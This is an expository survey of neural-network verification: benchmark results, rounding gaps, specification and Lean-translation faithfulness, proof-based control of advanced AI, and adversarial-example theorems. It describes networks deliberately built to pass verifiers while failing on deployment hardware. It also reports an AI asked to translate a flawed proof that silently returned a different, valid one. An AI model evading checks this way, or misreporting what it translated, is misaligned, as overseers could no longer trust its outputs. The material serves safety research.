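The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A network with d inputs that applies f to each input separately and averages the results still always outputs 1. On a box-shaped piece, the interval method gives a lower bound of 1 minus the box's average side width, so proving that the output is at least 0.5 requires boxes whose average side width is at most 0.5. Each such box has a volume of at most 0.5ᵈ, and together the boxes have to fill a cube of volume 1, so the proof needs at least 2ᵈ of them. That is about a million boxes for 20 inputs and about 10⁹²⁵ for 3,072 inputs,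 the number of colour values in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

Better bounds can eliminate this particular explosion. The leading tools carry linear expressions through the network instead of plain ranges. They record the first unit as x + 1 and the second as x, so the difference is exactly 1 without any splitting. But this method is exact only for units that stay on, or stay off, throughout the piece. If x runs from −1 to 1, the graph of max(0, x) has a bend, and the tool has to enclose it between straight lines, for example 0 below and (x + 1)/2 above. The gap between the lines loosens the bounds, and the looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

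A verifier can remove the bend by splitting the problem into two cases, one where the unit is on and one where it is off. A network has finitely many on/off patterns, so this method is complete, given enough time. However, k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ patterns, and by the hardness theorem, unless P = NP, every way of splitting will take an enormous amount of time on some networks. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

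### What the best tools can verify

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report how 13 tools performed on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem, or *instance*, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, often a few minutes or less. A tool earned 10 points for correctly answering "holds" or "violated", earned nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. On each set of instances, or *benchmark*, the organisers gave the best tool a score of 100 and scaled the others accordingly. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances.

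The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points and had also won the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a newcomer that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,278.6 points. It solved 3,108 instances and incurred no penalties in the main track.

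The competition also included a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits the problem into subproblems. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Violations are often easy to find, but proving that none exist usually requires computationally intensive methods such as splitting.

The table shows the winner's results on ten of the benchmarks.

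| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision warnings) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logical formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| TLL (randomly generated networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
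| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (32-by-32 pictures) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA (digits and small pictures) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

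The winning tool solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Nearly all of its 209 failures involved image classifiers. On traffic signs, tools found violations but never proved that a property held.

The overall figure of 94% is a poor guide to how often verification would succeed on a network chosen for real use. Almost a third of the instances come from SafeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without them the winner's share is 91%. Other benchmarks are harder than a random sample would be, because their designers removed the instances that simple methods could prove.

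Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so the organisers can penalise a wrong "holds" only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT returned "holds" on all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all pictures with known counterexamples, and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks and was not entered in the benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so its vision transformer result needs independent confirmation. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every "holds".

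### Size, inputs and language models

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner proved all 18 of VGGNet16's properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, so very few of the network's inputs vary, and most of its units probably stay on or stay off for every allowed input. Other properties allow every pixel to change, so this doesn't fully explain the result, but 18 instances are too few to show how the tools would do on such properties in general. The TLL networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all of them.

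Each of the two vision transformers has only two or three layers. Their specification lets every colour value change by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital picture. A *transformer* relies on attention, which weighs parts of the input against one another. Attention multiplies computed quantities together and applies exponentials, and both are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU, which has a single bend. The benchmark uses shallow, narrow models with one normalisation step replaced, because full-sized ones would have been too difficult to verify. The resulting models classify only about 60% of test pictures correctly.

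Language models are also transformers, and the largest with published weights have around a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many as these. Research on verifying them is at an early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes certified bounds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The bounds concern attention in individual layers near the input, on a handful of text samples, and do not guarantee anything about the text the model produces.

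Text also has no convenient equivalent of slightly changing every pixel in an image. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that to guarantee a property for all strings up to some length, a sound verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every string, which is infeasible for all but the shortest lengths. Verification therefore requires a set of inputs with usable structure, such as the strings a formal grammar allows.

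SafeNLP avoids the problem by verifying much less. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies them, for example to detect users asking whether they are talking to a machine. The specification requires the network to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest box containing the numbers for a sentence and several automatically generated variants. Verification tools handle this well, but their proofs cover only the small network, not the language model, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

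### Worst cases and training for verifiability

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so real networks may be much easier to verify, and the competition results partly support this. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded much as above, and four tools solved all 100 instances. Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each. These results do not show that a given image classifier will be easy to verify, and several of the benchmarks above contain classifiers that are not.

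How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is built as well as on what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote a program, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its units switch between on and off. Most of the verification tools solved fewer instances after the rewriting, although the top two solved all 120. If rewriting a network can make it harder to verify, developers may also be able to make networks easier to verify.

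*Certified training* does this by computing bounds while the network learns. For each training example, the developer works out the worst output that the bounds allow within the permitted change, and adjusts the weights to improve it. Training then favours networks that both give the right answer and have tight bounds. One of the competition's benchmarks uses six networks trained this way. The benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture.

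| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved unchanged | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

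The loss of accuracy is large. Networks trained only for accuracy have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for about a decade. A guarantee against changes of 2/255 lowers this to about 85%, and one against changes of 8/255, which is still only 3% of the brightness range, lowers it to below 60%. The small size of these networks may explain some of the gap with ordinary ones, but not the drop of 26 percentage points between 2/255 and 8/255, since the architecture is the same. A buyer who wants a proof about altered pictures therefore gets a system that makes many more mistakes on ordinary ones.

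Verification also takes a lot of computing even after certified training. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, using about 35 days of computing without an answer. These timeouts can obscure which network is more robust. At 2/255, the standard network's proved share could lie between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on how the unfinished checks would have turned out, and the wide network's between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network may be more robust, and a better verifier could reverse the two networks' order without any change to either. Randomised smoothing, a statistical alternative, avoids computing bounds through the layers but gives a probabilistic guarantee.

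It is doubtful whether training for verifiability can be extended to language models. One approach would limit how fast a model's output can change as its input changes, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this would conflict with what these models have to do. A limit on each layer compounds into a very loose bound for the whole model, and it forces attention to spread out, whereas tasks that resemble running an algorithm require the model to focus sharply on one part of the input. The limit also applies to the numbers that represent words, and two sentences with nearly the same numbers may need different answers.

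## What a proof leaves out about the deployed system

A verifier proves facts about a mathematical formula for a network, and the deployed system can be unsafe even if the proof is correct. The computer that runs the network does not compute the formula exactly, which researchers call the *implementation gap*. The specification may also differ from what people want, which is the *specification gap*.

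### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in *floating point*, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 64-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, but just above that it can represent only the even ones. A computer working out 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore has to round 2⁵³ + 1. It rounds down to 2⁵³ and gets 0. If it works out 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it never has to round and gets 1.

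Networks add up long lists of products in every layer, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On parallel hardware the order can also vary from run to run, so the same picture may produce slightly different outputs.

Verifiers use floating point too, and careful ones account for their own rounding by computing an interval, with the lower end rounded down and the upper end rounded up, so that it always contains the exact answer. This makes the proof valid for the formula, but not necessarily for the machine. Suppose the verifier computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right. Every step is exact, so it correctly proves that the sum is 1. A machine that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ still outputs 0. Had the verifier used the machine's order, it would have obtained the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

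In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that this can happen under any fixed rounding rule if the machine may add numbers in any order. The linear bounds that leading verifiers use have the same weakness. They bound the ideal network rather than the deployed one, and the two can differ arbitrarily. Someone who knows where a network will run can design it so that the ideal version behaves well and the deployed version behaves badly. One of the group's test networks classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Another network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same type of processor when the machine processed ten images at a time instead of one.

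Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on such networks, including β-CROWN, a forerunner of the tool that won the 2026 verification competition. All eight detected the easiest case that depended on the order of addition, but none detected the hardest such case or the case that depended on precision. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, so missing it matters only to a user who cannot rule out other environments.

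All these networks were sabotaged. In a network that has not been tampered with, rounding differences are usually tiny and change the answer only where two classes nearly tie. The implementation gap is therefore most worrying for a buyer who does not trust the network's supplier.

Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help, because it proves facts only about the formula. Covering every order of addition would help, but the number of orders is enormous, and the group suspects that finding the order with the lowest result is NP-hard. They suggest verifying for a fixed environment instead. The machine must use the same order, precision and rounding every time, and the verifier must follow them step by step. The guarantee covers only that configuration, so a new processor, library or batch size requires a new proof.

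An alternative is *fixed-point* arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point. Addition then works as it does for whole numbers, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result unless a total grows too large to store. Multiplication still rounds, but by a limited amount that a verifier can account for. The drawback is a much narrower range of numbers, which designers have to plan for.

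Even a proof that gets the arithmetic right holds only if the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### Formalising "do no harm"

Suppose a developer has closed the implementation gap and wants to prove that a medical chatbot never gives harmful advice. The developer first has to define harm, including whether a side effect counts if the drug cures the disease. The developer also has to define when advice causes harm, since patients sometimes get worse after good advice. One option is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the chatbot had stayed silent. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann gives an example of such a specification, which puts an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing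 nothing. Somebody then has to choose the limit, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the advice.

The specification also needs a world model that predicts how advice will affect a particular patient, including whether the patient will follow it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider avoiding this requirement by forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful. That would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, which is hard to find when its inner workings are opaque.

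Developers can replace harm in the specification with something easier to measure, such as the number of patients who report feeling worse. This measure may track harm in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a system optimises the measure, for instance by discouraging patients from reporting. The better the system is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be. Developers can instead have a system learn the specification from human choices, but the same choices can fit several different sets of preferences. The learned specification is typically a network that people cannot read, so they cannot check whether it captures what they meant.

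A developer can also choose a rule that is stricter than necessary. A system with no incentive to influence the outside world would be safe in many respects, but a medical adviser has to influence its patients to be useful. Narrow rules work better. Dalrymple's group suggests requiring that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. These rules leave out most of what people mean by harm, but engineers can state them exactly.

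### Translating into a formal language

People write most requirements in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them before a verifier can use them. AI systems now do this for mathematics, translating textbooks and papers into Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. A checked proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't establish that the statement and its proof match the original text. *LeanSide* (2026) calls this match faithfulness.

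Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of a mismatch between a written proof and its Lean version. The written proof makes a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. They asked ChatGPT to translate this proof into Lean. It instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. A reader who saw only that the translation had passed could easily conclude that the written proof was right.

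A formal proof of a research result can also differ from the published proof. OpenAI recently proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean version needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound on the pressure by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check therefore leaves the paper's own argument unchecked, though they accept that the theorem is correct and do not claim that the paper contains an error.

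This sort of mismatch hardly matters for a safety guarantee, because any valid proof of the right statement is enough, but a mismatch in the statement itself is serious. In another of their examples, a text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean accepts a theorem about n anyway. In a safety specification, the same convention could turn "wait for the shortest time that clears the junction" into a wait of zero if no waiting time clears it.

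Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, announced in spring 2026, shows that a proof checker can accept many wrong statements. Lean accepted about 45,000 definitions and theorems. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly by using other AI systems.

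Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on faithful translation, which they conclude is harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can tell, for every definition of the form "the smallest n for which this equation has no whole-number solution", whether the number exists, even with the help of a device that solves the halting problem. The device could settle the question for n = 0, then for n = 1, and so on, but the search would never end if the equation had a solution for every n.

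This follows if the translator has to deliver a proved theorem whenever the definition makes sense and refuse whenever it doesn't. A translator with a weaker requirement could write "such a number exists" into the formal statement and leave the prover to establish it. The translation would then be faithful whether or not the number exists, but some true statements would never be proved.

People have to read the formal statement, which can be easy even if the proof is huge. Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the statement of the theorem fits on one. A specification for a car in traffic would be far longer, and people would also have to read the definitions it depends on. Ammann expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI takes over the search for proofs, and wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden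 assumptions.

### Proofs as a way to control advanced AI

Some researchers want to base the control of advanced AI on proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that however intelligent a machine becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. An AI system could write the program and the proof, but not the checker, which can be as short as 300 lines. Drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would also need a valid proof before acting, so an attacker would have to get past a check at every stage.

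Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed programs will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, a network would discover an algorithm, and AI tools would convert it into ordinary code with a proof. This would avoid the difficulties of verifying large networks, but only if the conversion is possible. They concede that a system may need human-level intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, in which case the method could arrive too late. They put more hope in a second AI that examines the first AI's network.

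Their argument that no other approach can guarantee safety uses Gödel's completeness theorem, not his incompleteness theorem. According to the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must be open to violation, and a capable AI may find out how to violate it.

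If a fully described finite machine is safe, a proof of its safety exists, but the proof could be too long for anyone to write down, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the machine is unsafe. The argument also requires a complete description of the people and surroundings that the machine affects, which nobody has.

Guaranteed Safe AI, proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, requires only a proved limit on the probability of harm. It also allows the world model to express uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether the model itself is right. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The value of ε has to come from measurement or judgement.

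### Modelling the physical world

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers objections from Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs about physical systems will only ever concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations". His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing itself and did not even rule out a short circuit in the computer. He adds that a strong guarantee would require detailed measurements of the starting conditions, so he does not expect provably safe DNA synthesisers or proofs that drones will never hurt anyone.

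The reply is that an inexact model can still support a guarantee if it errs on the safe side. Knowing only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a part which melts at 80 degrees will not melt. For viruses, the proposal is to test whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and to treat the virus as dangerous if one could. This would not require simulating a whole body. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection of human cells, not other forms of harm. Still, it partly answers Dickson's objection, because it shows that a useful specification may need much less modelling than "causes no harm".

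Dalrymple's group gives two further answers. The first is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is doubtful, because a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong and so needs a model that is accurate in many more situations than a plan does, since a plan needs only one route that works. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but the model may still be inaccurate.

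A monitor can partly protect against a wrong model. It compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. In one such design, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving that the advanced system will always behave well.

A guarantee depends on assumptions, and monitoring checks whether they still hold, so a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is mistaken to say that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The same commenter calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible, and this objection is harder to dismiss where people are involved. Another commenter on the post asks how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify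 that an AI system must not exploit it.

The two sides largely agree about chatbots. According to the reply, the method does not suit them because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety, and it suits few problems that depend on what individual people do. The reply recommends the method for areas with well-established science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. This is much more modest than Tegmark and Omohundro's position that anyone who wants to be sure an advanced AI never lies should run only versions that provably never lie.

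Dickson also asks how a user could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof is about. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system, but the user still has to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has put £59 million into developing this approach. The original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped that showing this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. David Dalrymple led the programme at first and is now its technical adviser. Ammann, the current director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

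ARIA has changed the plan twice because AI advanced faster than it expected. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team, shortly before applications closed, because it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to appear soon anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools that help people and AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects with £22 million are now testing whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

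ARIA's new focus favours systems that are easier to model, since a program is already written in a formal language, though ARIA does not say that modelling the physical world proved too hard. The earlier projects on physical systems are continuing. To model pharmaceutical supply chains, for example, a team led by the start-up HASH first interviewed more than 80 people who work in them.

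## Limits on robustness to small changes in the input

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers first reported them for neural networks in 2013, when they found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly. Robustness to small changes is easier to specify than harmlessness, which is one reason so much work on verification concerns it. But a verifier can prove robustness only for a classifier that is robust, and several theorems suggest that robustness may be impossible for accurate classifiers.

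### Measuring a small change

A classifier receives a picture as a list of values between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), one for each colour of each pixel. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, and ImageNet pictures usually have 150,528. One common measure of an alteration, called the per-pixel or ℓ∞ measure, is the largest change to any single value. It is usually stated in grey levels of 1/255, so 8/255 means eight levels. The other is Euclidean distance, or ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

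The two measures allow different changes. Changing all n values in a picture by c moves it a Euclidean distance of c√n, so changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it 1.74. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 is much shorter, but it allows a single value to change by half its full range.

A classifier is robust within radius ε of an input if it gives the same answer for every input at most ε away. *Certified robustness* is a proof of this, and *certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists. *Robust accuracy* usually means the share that it still gets right under a standard set of attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed where the standard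 ones fail. Because new attacks kept breaking published defences, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) developed one of the first certificates for trained networks in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. It guaranteed an error rate of at most 35% on images of handwritten digits if no pixel value changed by more than 0.1.

### Distance to the nearest error

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all of the sphere's points therefore lie close to any cut that divides it in half. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. A related theorem, an isoperimetric inequality, shows that among all regions of a given size, a round cap has the fewest points near it. So even a small region of any shape is close to most of the sphere.

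In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied this to the region where a classifier makes mistakes. They trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack that moved along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

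They proved that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at most about 0.10 away on average. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000, to one in ten million, raises that bound only to about 0.23.

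The bound applies only if the network makes some errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, better suited to the task, on 50 million points, and it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on one million points, it had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion.

Pictures do not lie on a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to a cube, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the probability density of a class is nowhere more than U times that of a uniform distribution, and the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. Then the share of the class that it either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by a Euclidean change of at most ε is at least

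1 − U × (1 − Φ(2.51ε)).

If a class fills half the cube evenly, U is 2, and at least 98% of the class is vulnerable to changes of length 1. Such a change is tiny in the CIFAR-10 format, where two random points of the cube are typically about 23 apart.

Real classes are much less spread out than that. Suppose each of the 3,072 values could cover only half of its range. The class would then fill 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, U would be about 10⁹²⁵, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than 26. Photographs of cats are far more concentrated still, since most ways of filling in the values look like static. Shafahi's group also attributes most of the vulnerability to the distribution of the data rather than the number of dimensions.

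For per-pixel changes, the theorem is weak even when U is small. For changes of up to 8/255, it guarantees only that at least 6% of a class that fills half the cube is vulnerable. No general theorem could guarantee more, because if the two classes differ in whether one value exceeds ½, a classifier that uses only that value is vulnerable just for the 6% of the class within 8/255 of the boundary.

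*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalised the argument to any input space where probability is concentrated in this way. According to *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), attackers can find the nearby errors in polynomial time if an input's values vary independently, but neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly related. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies an isoperimetric inequality to networks with random weights, but trained weights are far from random.

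One version of the argument does apply to real photographs, because it needs only random noise around a single picture. It uses the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains that inequality. Suppose normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every value of an ImageNet picture, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Then at least half of the copies lie within a distance of 0.23 of an error, although the noise has moved each copy a distance of about 39 from the original. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, so the clean picture may be further from an error.

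Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the input space trained networks assign to each class. They started from random noise, changed it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence, and counted the directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, there were about 3,060 directions out of 3,072, while real pictures of one class vary in only 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer directions, but even the most robust had about 250, and most of the images they classified as cats still looked like static. Because every image began as noise, the counts partly reflect how little the noise had to change. They still support the paper's explanation that the region a network classifies as "cat" extends so far that every picture is close to it. The large error regions that the concentration argument needs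 therefore exist in practice, but they come from how networks learn, not from the pictures.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues published an example in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data or computing power it has. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the class with probability 95% and its opposite otherwise, and many weak features. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for class +1 or −0.03 for class −1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.87% of the time.

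An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 hardly affects the strong feature, but can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on their average falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

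No way of combining the features avoids this trade-off. On unaltered inputs, the strong feature conflicts with the weak ones 5% of the time, and the weak ones are right. After the attack, they conflict 95% of the time, and the strong one is right. The classifier has no way to distinguish the two cases, so following the strong feature in a conflict increases robustness but reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. Since conflicts are 19 times as common under attack, a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

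The theorem assumes that the robust evidence is wrong 5% of the time while the fragile evidence is almost perfect. People label photographs, and they rarely change their minds when an attacker alters the picture by a few grey levels. Nearly all the evidence that determines the label must therefore survive small changes, so the assumption looks false for most pictures.

Small changes to a picture can make its original label wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that attacks had altered by up to 8/255 to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimated that people would agree with the original labels about 90% of the time, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer fit their labels. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore require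 a classifier to keep labelling a picture "horse", for example, even when it no longer looks like a horse. People may also be less robust than this estimate suggests, because the attacks were designed to fool a network, and nobody can calculate which changes would best fool a particular person.

In practice, robust classifiers do lose accuracy. The usual way to make them is *adversarial training*, in which the developer attacks each training picture and teaches the network to classify the altered version correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such models with ordinary ones, nearly always of the same or a closely related architecture. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

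Some of this loss is avoidable. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers to form internal representations similar to those of an image generator. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. The networks could not have improved on both measures at once if they had already reached a limit like the one in Tsipras's example.

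### The price of memorising noisy labels

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that robustness can require very large networks. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant* L, the largest possible ratio between the change in a function's output and the distance its input moves. When L is small, small changes to the input have small effects. Suppose a network with k parameters learns from m examples with n values each, and some of the labels contain random errors. If the network fits the examples more closely than those errors should allow, L must be at least on the order of √(mn/k). Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes about mn parameters, n times as many as fitting them without regard to smoothness.

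The proof uses concentration again. On concentrated data, most values of a function with Lipschitz constant L lie within about L/√n of their average, so the function barely varies. It has to vary to match random errors in m labels, and the chance that any one function varies in the right way is roughly e^(−mn/L²). With k parameters there are roughly e^k functions to choose from, so one of them is likely to match the errors only if k is at least about mn/L².

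For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, mn is about 150 million. The result assumes that the data are concentrated in all n dimensions, which is not true of real pictures. Pictures of a class vary in only about 20 directions, and if only those directions count, the requirement falls to about a million parameters, which most current networks exceed. The result also assumes that the network memorises errors in its labels, which a developer can avoid by stopping training earlier. Human vision is not a direct test of the result, because people do not learn to see by memorising mislabelled pictures.

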